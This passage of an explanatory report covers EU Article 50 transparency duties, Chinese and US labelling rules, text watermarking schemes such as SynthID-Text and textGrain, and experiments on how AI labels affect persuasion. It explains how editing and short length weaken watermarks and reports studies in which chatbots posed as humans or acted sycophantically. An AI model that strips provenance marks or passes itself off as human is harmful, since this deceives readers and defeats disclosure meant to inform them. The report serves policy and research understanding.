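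One prominent notice at the start will usually be enough. The Commission expects repeated reminders in riskier settings, such as AI companions, services for children, and financial or health advice. Its examples do not include political conversation, so a chatbot that argues for a candidate for half an hour probably needs only one notice. That notice does not have to disclose that the chatbot is arguing for a candidate.

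The second paragraph requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and to make a detector available. The mark and detector must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable (able to work with other companies' systems), as far as technically feasible. The duty does not cover light editing. The provider need not mark the library letter if the resident writes it herself and a model corrects her grammar, but must mark it if the model writes it from a one-line request. Summaries need a mark but translations do not, so a propagandist could write an article by hand and have a model translate it into 20 languages, and none of the versions would need a mark.

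The third paragraph covers systems that use biometric data, such as faces or voices, to infer people's emotions or sort people into categories. It does not apply to written text.

The fourth paragraph can require a visible label on persuasive writing. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The Commission counts communicating opinions as informing, so an AI-written editorial is covered. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, health and the environment, and they can be purely local. Private correspondence does not count as published. The rule also excludes a news summary that a chatbot gives to a single user, and ordinary product advertising unless it makes claims about subjects such as health or sustainability.

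As an exception, a deployer can leave off the label if a human has reviewed the text or had editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Reviewers must know the subject and at least check the facts, not just the spelling. The public should be able to find contact details for whoever is responsible. The exception no longer applies if an AI substantially reworks the text after sign-off.

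If a Friends of the Library association in a European town, rather than one resident, sends the letter to every household, the association is probably a deployer and the letter is probably published text on a matter of public interest. It then needs a label unless, for example, the treasurer has checked the figures and the association takes responsibility for the letter under its own name and address. Most organised campaigns could easily meet these conditions.

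The exception is reasonable in that readers can hold a responsible editor to account whichever tool produced the words. But a model may have written every sentence of an unlabelled text, so a missing label is weak evidence that a person wrote it. The required fact-check would also miss a misleading selection of true claims.

The fifth paragraph requires these notices to be clear and to reach people by the time they first encounter the system or text. National authorities handle most enforcement. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

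### Which duties apply, and since when

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed some of its deadlines. As Morgan Lewis explains in *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026), it delayed only one Article 50 duty, machine-readable marking, and only for systems already on the market. That extension ended on 2 December 2026, so all of Article 50's duties now apply.

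| Duty | Who has it | Applies since |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are talking to an AI | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark output from systems launched on or after 2 August | Provider | Launch |
| Mark output from older systems | Provider | 2 December 2026 |
| Give notice of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose deepfakes and public-interest text | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

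Deployers do not have to go back and label content that they generated before August.

### The code of practice and the EU icon

Article 50 sets out what marks and labels must achieve but not how to make them. Independent experts described the methods in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which has one section for providers and another for deployers. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance another way.

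By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed at least one section, according to the European Commission. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the section on marking. The list does not include xAI, the developer of Grok, but the law applies to companies whether or not they sign.

The code requires text in a file, such as a PDF or Word document, to carry both a watermark and digitally signed metadata, which is information about the text stored alongside it in the file. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply on a screen, needs only the watermark because it has nowhere to store metadata. The code exempts texts shorter than 200 tokens, the words or parts of words that a model generates one at a time. That is roughly 150 English words, so most social media posts are exempt.

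Providers must generally offer their detectors free of charge, but they may restrict access for free-form text to verified experts such as journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators, because the results are less reliable and could mislead the public. Signatories also have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. Otherwise, somebody with a suspicious article would have to try each company's detector in turn.

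The section for deployers specifies a visible label whose main element is the capital letters "AI". Deployers can use a free EU icon or an equivalent of their own. The EU icon has a basic version with only the letters, one that adds the word "generated", and one that adds "modified". In user tests in several EU countries, people noticed and understood the icon better when it included a word. On published text, the label should go where readers see it without clicking, such as at the top of the page or beside the headline.

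Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that the label is meant to show a text's origin, not its trustworthiness. It does not show who wanted the text written or why, though a separate EU regulation requires political advertising to carry notices about its sponsors.

### China and the United States

China's measures on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, also cover plain text. Providers must put a visible notice in or beside the text and add a hidden label to the file's metadata that identifies the provider. People who post generated content must declare it. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and, if they find it, show readers a notice. If they find no label but detect other signs of AI generation, they must mark the content as suspected to be AI-generated.

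The Chinese rules have no exception for text that an editor has reviewed. A user can ask a provider for a copy without the visible notice, but the provider must make the user responsible for labelling it and keep records of the recipient for at least six months. These records make it easier to trace both deceptive campaigns and dissidents. Under the EU guidelines, by contrast, the marking process should not handle information about who created the content.

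California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, and to offer a free detector. It does not cover text. Lawmakers passed it in 2024 and later moved its start to 2 August 2026. An older California law, in force since 2019, covers some text. It prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. Operators can comply by disclosing that the account is a bot. The law defines a bot as an account that runs almost entirely without a person, so it does not apply to someone who pastes a chatbot's arguments into their own posts.

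More than half of US states have rules on AI in election messages, and most of them target realistic fake images, audio or video. Florida, for example, requires a disclaimer on political adverts in which generated content appears to show a real person doing something that never happened, if the aim is to harm a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot measure. New York's definition of deceptive media mentions text, but it also requires the item to be visually or audibly indistinguishable from reality, a test that a letter is unlikely to meet. Such rules can also conflict with free speech. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws against deceptive election content, one of them on First Amendment grounds.

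| Rule | Does it cover plain text? | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| EU, marking by providers | Yes, from 200 tokens under the code | Nothing |
| EU, disclosure by deployers | Yes, on matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed it and takes responsibility | A label |
| China's labelling measures | Yes | A label |
| California AI Transparency Act | No | Nothing on text |
| California bot law | Yes, from automated accounts that sell or seek votes deceptively | A notice that the account is a bot |
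| Most state rules on political adverts | Rarely | A disclaimer on fake images, audio or video |

The American focus on pictures and sound is understandable, because a cloned voice makes a candidate appear to say something they never said, while a generated letter usually goes out in the name of someone who agrees with it. As a result, the library letter needs no AI label in most of the United States, and neither would a chatbot-written letter full of invented statistics.

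### How a word-list watermark works

A watermark for plain text has to be in the choice of words, since the text contains nothing else. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described a simple version in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). It relies on how a model generates text, one token at a time, by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and then drawing one.

1. Before each draw, the software combines the preceding token with a secret key. It uses the result to split the vocabulary, in a way that looks random, into a favoured list and the rest.
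2. It slightly raises the probability of every favoured token, and the model then draws as usual. If "weekends" and "Saturdays" fit about equally well and only "Saturdays" is on the favoured list, the model becomes more likely to write "Saturdays". If only one word fits, the model will write it whichever list it is on.
3. The next token gets a new split. No word is favoured all the time, so the reader has no pattern to notice.
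4. To check a text, software that has the key recreates the split at each position and counts the favoured tokens. It does not need to run the model.

A person writing without the key will hit the favoured list about as often as chance predicts. The detector therefore measures how far the count exceeds the number expected by chance:

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $g$ is the number from the favoured list, and $\gamma$ is the share expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of the count, so $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which $g$ exceeds the count expected by chance.

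If the favoured list contains half the vocabulary, $\gamma = 0.5$. An unmarked text of 200 tokens would then contain 100 favoured tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 7.07. A text with 130 favoured tokens has $z = 30/7.07 = 4.24$. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts of this length would score so high.

In a 40-token post with 26 favoured tokens, the share is again 65%. The number expected by chance is 20, with a standard deviation of 3.16, so $z$ is only 1.90. About 4% of unmarked posts of this length would have at least 26 favoured tokens by chance.

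The difference arises because the excess grows in proportion to the length of the text, while chance variation grows only with the square root of the length. At a constant 65%, $z$ equals $0.3\sqrt{T}$, so a text needs 178 tokens to reach 4, the threshold Kirchenbauer and colleagues used in their main example. A stronger watermark would reach the threshold with fewer tokens but interfere more with the model's choice of words.

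A lower threshold would detect more watermarked short posts, but it would also flag more posts that people wrote. Suppose a watermarked model wrote 1,000 of 10,000 comments, each 40 tokens long, and people wrote the rest. A detector that flags every comment with at least 26 favoured tokens would catch about 570 of the model's comments, but it would also flag about 360 that people wrote, so nearly four in ten of its flags would be wrong.

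An investigator can do much better by combining posts from the same account. Ten of the 40-token posts contain 400 tokens in total, which gives a $z$ of 6 at the same 65% share.

Watermarking also requires that the model have some choice of wording. Even a long list of election dates and polling stations leaves hardly any room for a watermark. A persuasive letter usually leaves more, because the same argument can be phrased in many ways.

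### SynthID-Text and textGrain

Google's SynthID-Text, which the company has used in its Gemini chatbot, replaces the single favoured list with a tournament. Dathathri, See and colleagues described it in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). In a simplified version, the model draws eight candidates for the next token, with likely tokens drawn more often and repeats allowed. The candidates then compete in pairs. In each round, the secret key and the preceding tokens give every candidate a score that looks random, and the higher score wins, with ties broken by chance. The model writes the token that is left after three rounds. The detector recalculates the scores and checks whether the chosen tokens scored higher than chance would predict.

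The model's own probabilities determine which candidates enter the tournament, so Google can configure the system to keep each token as likely, averaged over the random scores, as it would be without the watermark. The researchers compared watermarked and ordinary replies across about 20 million Gemini responses and found no significant difference in how users rated them. This removes the common objection that watermarking makes writing worse. Short texts remain a problem because they contain too few token choices for the watermark to be detected reliably.

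Google released the code for SynthID-Text in 2024, so other developers can use it. In July 2026 Google announced that it would sign the EU code. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI among Google's SynthID partners. SynthID also includes watermarks for images, audio and video, so a partner does not necessarily use the text version.

OpenAI has its own text watermarking system, called textGrain. In October 2026 it announced that it would watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in the EU (Abu-Fadel, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, 2026). Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can turn watermarking on anywhere in the world. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The company is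 giving researchers access to the detector first.

People who run influence operations with ChatGPT from outside the EU will presumably get unmarked text, even if they intend it for European readers. Under this geographical limit, the articles that Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to write for invented journalists would not have been watermarked.

### What copying and editing do to a mark

Metadata is stored separately from the text in a file, so copying a paragraph from a Word document into a social media post leaves the metadata behind. A digital signature lets software check whether someone has altered the metadata, but it does not keep the metadata attached to copied text. Text without metadata could have been written by a person, generated by a model whose provider doesn't add any, or copied from a file that had metadata.

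A watermark survives copying, and even printing, because it is in the words themselves. If the library letter came from a watermarked model, someone could photograph the neighbour's copy, convert the photo to text and run the detector on that text.

Editing is a bigger problem. New words land on the favoured list only as often as chance predicts, so they reduce the excess of favoured words. In the word-list scheme, replacing one word also changes the split for the token after it. If editing scrambles half of the 200-token text, the expected number of favoured tokens falls from 130 to 115 and $z$ drops from 4.24 to 2.12. A resident who changes a few lines of a full-page letter will probably leave enough of the mark to detect, but she won't if she rewrites the whole letter in her own words. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI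 found in its own tests that editing can weaken its watermark.

A high watermark score on a long text is strong evidence that a watermarked model chose most of the wording. It doesn't show whether the claims are true or who came up with them, and a forger might have imitated the watermark to discredit a human writer. The code requires providers to test how well their systems withstand such imitation. A low score is much weaker evidence, because the text could be short, heavily edited, written by a person, or generated by a model that uses no watermark.

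Other detectors look for the typical style of AI writing and need no mark. Early ones were unreliable. OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023, after reporting that it recognised only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Newer ones are far better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared several detectors and found that the best had error rates near zero, even on passages of 50 words or fewer.

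Bontcheva and colleagues nevertheless judged in June 2026 that style detectors were not mature enough to meet the law's requirements. Their caution seems justified for a legal duty, because a detector that recognises text from today's models may fail on text from the next one. Even a detector that wrongly flagged one human text in 1,000 would flag 1,000 of every million posts that people wrote. Style detectors are useful for finding accounts that deserve a closer look, but a single flag is weak evidence against a particular person.

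A provider could also store everything its model generates and check suspicious texts against that record. This would work on short posts, but the provider would have to keep copies of what users had the model write. The code permits such logs only as a supplement to other marks and limits how long companies can keep them.

### From a software mark to a visible label

Someone has to check for a watermark or metadata and display the result before readers can learn anything from it. EU law does not require anyone to do this for text. A provider that watermarks its output has met its own duty, even if no reader ever learns that the text was generated. A deployer must add a separate label to public-interest text even if it is watermarked, because readers must be able to see the disclosure without special tools.

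Platforms could check posts for watermarks and show a notice when they find one. The European Commission does not treat platforms as deployers when they only pass on other people's content, and it encourages but does not require them to preserve the marks. The largest platforms have a separate duty to reduce risks to elections and public debate, and looking for marks is one way to do so. China requires platforms to turn hidden labels into visible ones, but its system relies mainly on metadata, which is lost when someone pastes the text into a post.

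If the resident lived in the EU and used ChatGPT, her library letter could contain a detectable watermark, but she would not have to label it because she is acting privately. Her neighbour would see no notice, and he could not check the letter himself because access to OpenAI's detector is starting with researchers. Whether a notice would have changed how he read the letter is a separate question.

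A fact-checker investigating a suspicious news site is in a better position, since the code gives fact-checkers access to the detectors and the site may have hundreds of long articles to test. Text watermarks will probably be most useful in such investigations. A visible label appears only if the publisher complies with the law, and the publisher of a fake news site has good reason not to. The watermark does not depend on the publisher's cooperation, but the site's readers will learn of it only if an investigator runs the test and publishes the result.

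## What readers do when told that a text is AI-generated

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested whether labelling a text as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. In July 2024 they gave each of 1,601 Americans a message about one of four policies: geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate), drug imports, salaries for college athletes, and the legal liability of social media platforms. GPT-4o wrote the messages, and the researchers corrected the factual errors.

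One group was told that an expert AI model had generated the text, a second that a policy expert had written it, and a third nothing about the author. Across all three groups, views shifted by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. This figure is a before-and-after change, but the comparison between labels is still fair.

| Comparison | Difference in attitude shift (points) | 95% interval |
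|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | +0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 |
| AI label against human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people judged the message to be or whether they intended to share it.

The comparison between the AI label and no label is the most relevant to policy, because text written by humans would normally carry no label. Given the interval, the AI label is unlikely to have reduced the shift by more than about 1.7 points, or 18% of the average shift.

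Of the people who saw a label, 92.0% believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. The share was 94.6% for the AI label and 89.3% for the human label. The 2025 preprint by Gallegos and colleagues gave the 94.6% figure as the share for both labels combined.

More seriously, 31% of the people who saw no label already thought AI had written the message, so the AI label changed who readers thought the author was in only about 64% of cases. If the label works only by changing that belief, the data are consistent with a reduction of up to about 2.7 points among the readers whose belief changed.

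Labelling a text as AI-generated may also make it slightly less persuasive than attributing it to a human expert. When the researchers left out people who disbelieved their label, the gap between the AI and human labels widened to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Older people shifted 3.13 points less with the AI label than with the human one.

The results date from 2024 and come from an online panel whose members were fairly used to AI text. The researchers chose subjects on which few people had firm views. They also called the AI an "expert", which may have offset some distrust. The messages relied on facts and evidence, which readers can weigh whoever wrote them. A label might do much more to weaken a letter in which an invented pensioner describes her lonely Saturdays since the library closed, because the letter's persuasiveness depends on her being real.

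Other research also suggests that the source matters little on average. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 people. AI and human communicators did not differ in their effect on attitudes or behaviour, but AI had less effect on people's intentions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also found that a prominent label did not reduce persuasion in live chatbot conversations.

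### Lower ratings for news and health messages

In other experiments, AI-origin labels do have an effect, usually on how readers rate the text. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and the UK. The label made people rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether humans or AI had written them. Such a label therefore gives readers little help in telling true headlines from false ones.

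Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, measured attitudes as well as ratings. They drew 3,861 British adults at random from postal addresses, a method that represents the public better than the volunteer panels in most of these studies. Participants read an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated it.

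The label lowered the article's accuracy rating by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and lowered interest in learning more about basic income by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. Support for basic income differed by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The label did not increase general concern about online misinformation.

This study is a weaker test of persuasion than the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. Everyone read an article and gave an opinion only afterwards, so the results don't show whether the article persuaded anybody, and if it didn't, the label had no persuasive effect to reduce.

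Readers can also distrust a text without finding fault with it. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people found news articles with an AI label less trustworthy but still rated them as accurate and fair. In another experiment, people found labelled headlines less credible whatever the topic, but were less willing to share them only when the news was political.

Health messages show a similar pattern. In December 2024, Long, Oyewole and colleagues (*The Disclosure Dilemma*) showed 1,500 US adults four posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. As far as the researchers knew, no AI had been involved in making the posts, but a notice that AI had generated or edited them lowered their credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale.

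People who saw the notice also learned less. Long and colleagues describe the loss as 17% less information, but their statistical model implies a 17% fall in the odds of a correct answer. Participants got about 79% of the answers right overall, so the share of correct answers fell by roughly 3 percentage points.

Some participants learned only after reading all four posts that the CDC had used AI and decided not to disclose it. They rated the agency half a point less trustworthy than people who had known from the start. An organisation therefore does better to disclose early if it expects people to find out, but it has a reason to leave the label off if it expects that nobody will.

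### How a rating can fall while attitudes stay the same

A label can lower a reader's rating of a text without changing his attitude to the issue. Suppose the neighbour reads the library letter, decides that the tax is good value for the opening hours it would pay for, and then learns from a label that AI wrote the letter. He may rate the letter as less credible, but he can still rely on the price and the opening hours when deciding whether to support the tax.

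The label may also affect attitudes too little to detect. Suppose the neighbour's attitude shift is proportional to how accurate he thinks the letter is. Without a label, he rates its accuracy at 70 out of 100, and his support rises by 10 points. The label lowers the rating to 66, a drop of 4% of the scale, as in the study by Wang and colleagues. His support would then rise by $10 \times 66/70 = 9.4$ points. Gallegos and colleagues planned their sample to detect a difference of 3 points, so they would probably miss one of 0.6. A difference that small could matter in a very close vote, but the letter would still have nearly all of its persuasive effect.

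Even warnings stronger than an AI label can change people's opinion of a source more than its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above a conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear. A basic notice that the chatbot was AI did not significantly change how people saw it. Banners that warned of sycophancy lowered trust in the chatbot and made people less likely to want to use it again, but had little effect on whether its advice swayed them.

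Not all the findings agree. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* summarises research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive. Strong arguments partly offset this effect, which fits the idea that a label matters less when the text itself gives readers good reasons to believe it.

Lower ratings can matter even if readers are just as persuaded by a text. If readers share an article less or don't look for more on the subject, it reaches fewer people. This would weaken any campaign that depends on sharing, whether it spreads propaganda or honest health information.

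### When a label helps misinformation

Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, found that labelling AI-generated text can be worse than leaving it unlabelled. In spring 2024 they had 433 people in China rate eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. A survey platform randomly added a red notice to some posts, stating that AI had generated the content.

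The notice lowered credibility ratings for accurate posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised them for misinformation. The published coefficients seem to imply a rise of about 0.7 points, which would be far larger than the effects on ratings in the news and health experiments.

Lin and Zhang suggest that people see machines as objective, which helps false claims that sound factual, but also as cold, which hurts careful explanations. They add that attitudes to AI are more favourable in China than in Western countries. The notice lowered ratings of accurate posts more among participants with more negative attitudes to AI.

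A simpler explanation is that the notice may have made readers less sure of their own judgement, which would move their ratings towards the middle of the scale. In a trial run, the researchers had kept only accurate posts that people found credible and false posts that people found fairly implausible. The shift would therefore make accurate posts seem less credible and false ones more credible, even if nobody thought of AI as objective.

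The experiment used only eight posts, and Altay and Gilardi found that labels lowered belief in false headlines as well as true ones, so it is not good evidence that AI labels generally promote misinformation. It does show that a label may fail to make readers more careful about truth, although that is often the stated reason for requiring one.

### Conversations with a supposed human

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots' earlier success in reducing belief in conspiracy theories depended on people knowing that they were talking to a machine. Each of the 955 participants described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief, such as a pseudoscientific claim, and GPT-4o argued against it in a two-round conversation. The researchers told some participants that GPT-4o was an AI and others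 that it was an "expert".

Confidence fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and by 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two descriptions. Instructing the model to write more like a person made no significant difference either. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts and evidence caused the drop in confidence.

The deception only partly worked. The researchers never stated that the expert was human. In closing comments, 45% of the expert group wrote about their partner as a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. More people dropped out of the expert group than the AI group (47.5% against 42.7%), but the result also held when the researchers assumed that dropouts had not changed their minds.

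A later experiment found a large difference. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the US and the UK with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Claude Sonnet 4 debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with them, either openly as an AI or disguised as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The disguise included backstories, delays and occasional spelling mistakes.

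Confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points when people knew they were talking to an AI, and by 5.9 points more (95% interval 2.6 to 9.2) when they believed they were talking to a human. The researchers had expected the AI label to help because they thought people would feel less judged by a machine. But participants saw the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and this difference statistically accounted for much of the 5.9-point gap.

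Part of the gap may exist because the researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left the more trusting people in that group. If those 87 had changed their minds only as much as the people with the AI label, including them would have reduced the gap from 5.9 points to about 4. If they had not changed their minds at all, including them would have reduced it to less than 2.

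Ballot and colleagues suggest that the remaining difference could be due to the subject, since people may be warier of AI on matters of health, or to growing distrust of chatbots between the two studies. Neither study had a group that was told nothing about its partner, so neither measures the effect of leaving a chatbot unlabelled. Their comparison is closer to the case of the Iranian operatives who invented seven journalists. If attributing the same words to an invented human makes them more persuasive, operators have another reason to keep presenting AI text as human.

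### What readers infer from a missing label

Labels can also affect how people read text that has no label. Suppose AI wrote 40 of the 100 posts in a feed, and 24 of those 40 are labelled. AI then wrote 16 of the 76 unlabelled posts, or 21%. A reader who assumes that a person wrote any unlabelled post will be wrong about one time in five.

A missing label is still some evidence of human authorship, since the chance that AI wrote a post was 40% before the reader looked for a label. How strong the evidence is depends on coverage. If $a$ is the share of posts that AI wrote, $c$ is the share of those that carry a label, and no human post carries one by mistake, then

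$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{no label}) = \frac{a(1-c)}{1-ac}$$

| AI posts with a label | Posts without a label, out of 100 | AI posts among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 64 | 4 | 6% |
| 60% | 76 | 16 | 21% |
| 33% | 87 | 27 | 31% |
| None | 100 | 40 | 40% |

Actual labelling coverage is closer to the middle rows than to the top one, at least for images and video. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues. The platforms labelled only 61% of test uploads that carried standard signals of AI origin, and 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified in a sample. Coverage is probably lower for text, because the EU code doesn't require watermarks on short posts and many publishers can use the exception for reviewed text.

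The AI posts that escape labelling are also more likely to be deceptive. Suppose 10 of the 40 AI posts are deceptive and their authors keep all 10 unlabelled. Deceptive AI posts then make up 10% of the whole feed but 13% of the posts without a label. A reader who trusts unlabelled posts more would be giving extra trust to the group with the higher share of deceptive posts.

Several experiments suggest that people take a missing label as a sign that content is authentic. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people who judged political news posts. When only some AI images carried a label, participants judged the unlabelled content more authentic. Labels also reduced their belief in posts and their willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

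Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found the same spillover in Germany with Instagram-style posts. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of AI images by about 0.27 standard deviations, and seeing them raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by about a fifth as much. The effect on each unlabelled image is small, but most images in a feed are unlabelled. In the feed of 100 posts, the gains across 76 unlabelled posts would add up to nearly two thirds of the losses across 24 labelled ones. Most of those gains would go to the 60 posts made by people, but the 16 unlabelled AI posts would also seem more authentic.

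Readers may treat an AI label as a sign of whether a post is true, not just of who made it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested labels on social media posts that paired claims with images. According to LeeYouk's summary, labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images, as intended, but also made people more receptive to false claims with human-made images and more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images.

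Explaining a labelling policy to readers may not stop them from finding unlabelled items more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes research on warnings about disputed content, in which items without a warning gained credibility even after researchers had explained the policy.

The same review describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles written by humans. Attributing a profile to AI reduced trust only if participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Labels may therefore have more effect in a feed, where labelled and unlabelled posts appear side by side, than in experiments like that of Gallegos and colleagues, in which each person reads one message. However, most of the direct evidence on spillovers concerns images, and the effects on text may be smaller because photographs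 offer a kind of proof that text doesn't.

### How a text was made and whether it misleads

A label can describe how someone made the content or warn that it may mislead. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared these two kinds of label in experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw a social media post with an AI-generated image that fact-checkers or journalists had found misleading, such as one of Donald Trump confronting police officers during an arrest.

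Every label reduced belief in the post's claim. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" reduced it by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label stating that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34.

In both experiments, the plain AI label made no significant difference to whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. The other three labels reduced sharing and liking in the first experiment. The plain label's lack of effect may be acceptable if the aim is to inform people about how content was made, but it is a serious weakness if the aim is to slow the spread of misinformation.

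People also read more into the plain label than it states. It described only how the image was made, but participants found it at least somewhat helpful for judging whether the content was true. Taking the label as a sign of falsehood gave the right answer in these experiments because every image was misleading, but it would give readers the wrong answer if the label were on an accurate letter about a library tax.

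A warning that content is misleading avoids this problem, but someone must first establish that the content is misleading. Software can detect a watermark automatically, whereas fact-checkers need time, and in politics one side will often dispute their verdict. Such warnings are therefore practical for a few widely shared falsehoods, but not for everything a model writes.

Wording can also convey how much AI contributed. Altay and Gilardi attribute readers' distrust of AI headlines to the assumption that AI did all the work. Long and colleagues report that this distrust disappeared when Altay and Gilardi gave people definitions in which AI had only helped with drafting or clarity. In the health experiment, however, changing only the word "generated" to "edited" made no significant difference. This is a bad sign for the EU icon, which relies on one word, "generated" or "modified", to make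 much the same distinction.

Longer explanations also have a drawback. LeeYouk describes a study of news disclosures that covered the use of AI, human oversight and accountability. Readers preferred the detail, and it made them check sources more, but it also made them less trusting and less willing to subscribe. More checking is good for the public, but a publisher that loses subscribers may not consider it a good result. LeeYouk also cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

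### What happens when labels become common

In nearly all of these experiments, people saw the label once or a few times. Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that warnings become less effective when repeated. Some of their participants said they missed the label at first, even though they were looking at a single post. People scrolling through hundreds of posts are likely to notice it less.

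Readers may also keep noticing the label but stop minding it. Before showing the article on basic income, Wang and colleagues gave half of their participants a short, neutral explanation of generative AI and its use in journalism. This reduced the loss of perceived accuracy caused by the label from about 0.24 points to about 0.08, although they had expected the loss to grow. Years of using chatbots may have the same effect, so the penalties measured in 2023 and 2024 could already be out of date.

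Distrust could also grow. Ballot and colleagues suggest that disappointing experiences with chatbots, poor-quality AI content and news about manipulation may have made people warier since the earlier experiments. The two trends could coexist, with readers accepting AI help on a council newsletter but distrusting it on vaccines. Labelling only the riskier content would keep labels rarer and perhaps more noticeable, but it would leave more AI text unlabelled, so a missing label would be even weaker evidence that a person wrote the text.

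## What readers do when told what a message is for

An AI-origin label tells readers that AI produced a text, but not why. A purpose disclosure tells them what a message or chatbot is meant to make people believe or do, and on whose behalf. Psychologists studied such disclosures for decades before chatbots existed, mostly with speeches and adverts.

### Persuasion knowledge and reactance

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that theories of persuasion had ignored what its targets know about it. People learn over the years what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to cope with them. When they notice a persuasion attempt, they use this knowledge to judge the persuader as well as the product.

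People can interpret the same words differently once they notice that someone is trying to persuade them. Suppose a friendly stranger at a bus stop tells a man how much her children loved the library on Saturdays. If he then learns that a campaign for a library tax pays her to stand there, her story starts to look like a sales technique, even if every word is true. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) describes three things he might now challenge: what she said, her trustworthiness, or the tactic itself. He may also challenge none of them and decide that a paid campaigner can still be right about the opening hours.

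Jack Brehm had proposed a different mechanism, called reactance, in 1966. According to *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory*, people who feel that something threatens their freedom want to restore it. Pressure to adopt an opinion can therefore make them keep their old one or move further from the message's position, however good its arguments are. Fransen and colleagues describe the reaction as a mixture of anger and counterarguing (thinking up objections).

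A purpose disclosure should make people examine the arguments more critically if it works through persuasion knowledge. If it works through reactance, it should also make them angry, and the words "this message is designed to change your mind" should provoke more resistance than a notice that gives only the topic and the position.

### Warnings and sponsorship notices before chatbots

*Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined experiments in which researchers warned people, a few minutes in advance, of a message that contradicted their views. Across 17 studies, warned people moved towards the message by 0.38 standard deviations less than people who received it without a warning. In seven studies that also had a group with neither warning nor message, people who received both still ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position than that group, though this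 estimate is much less certain.

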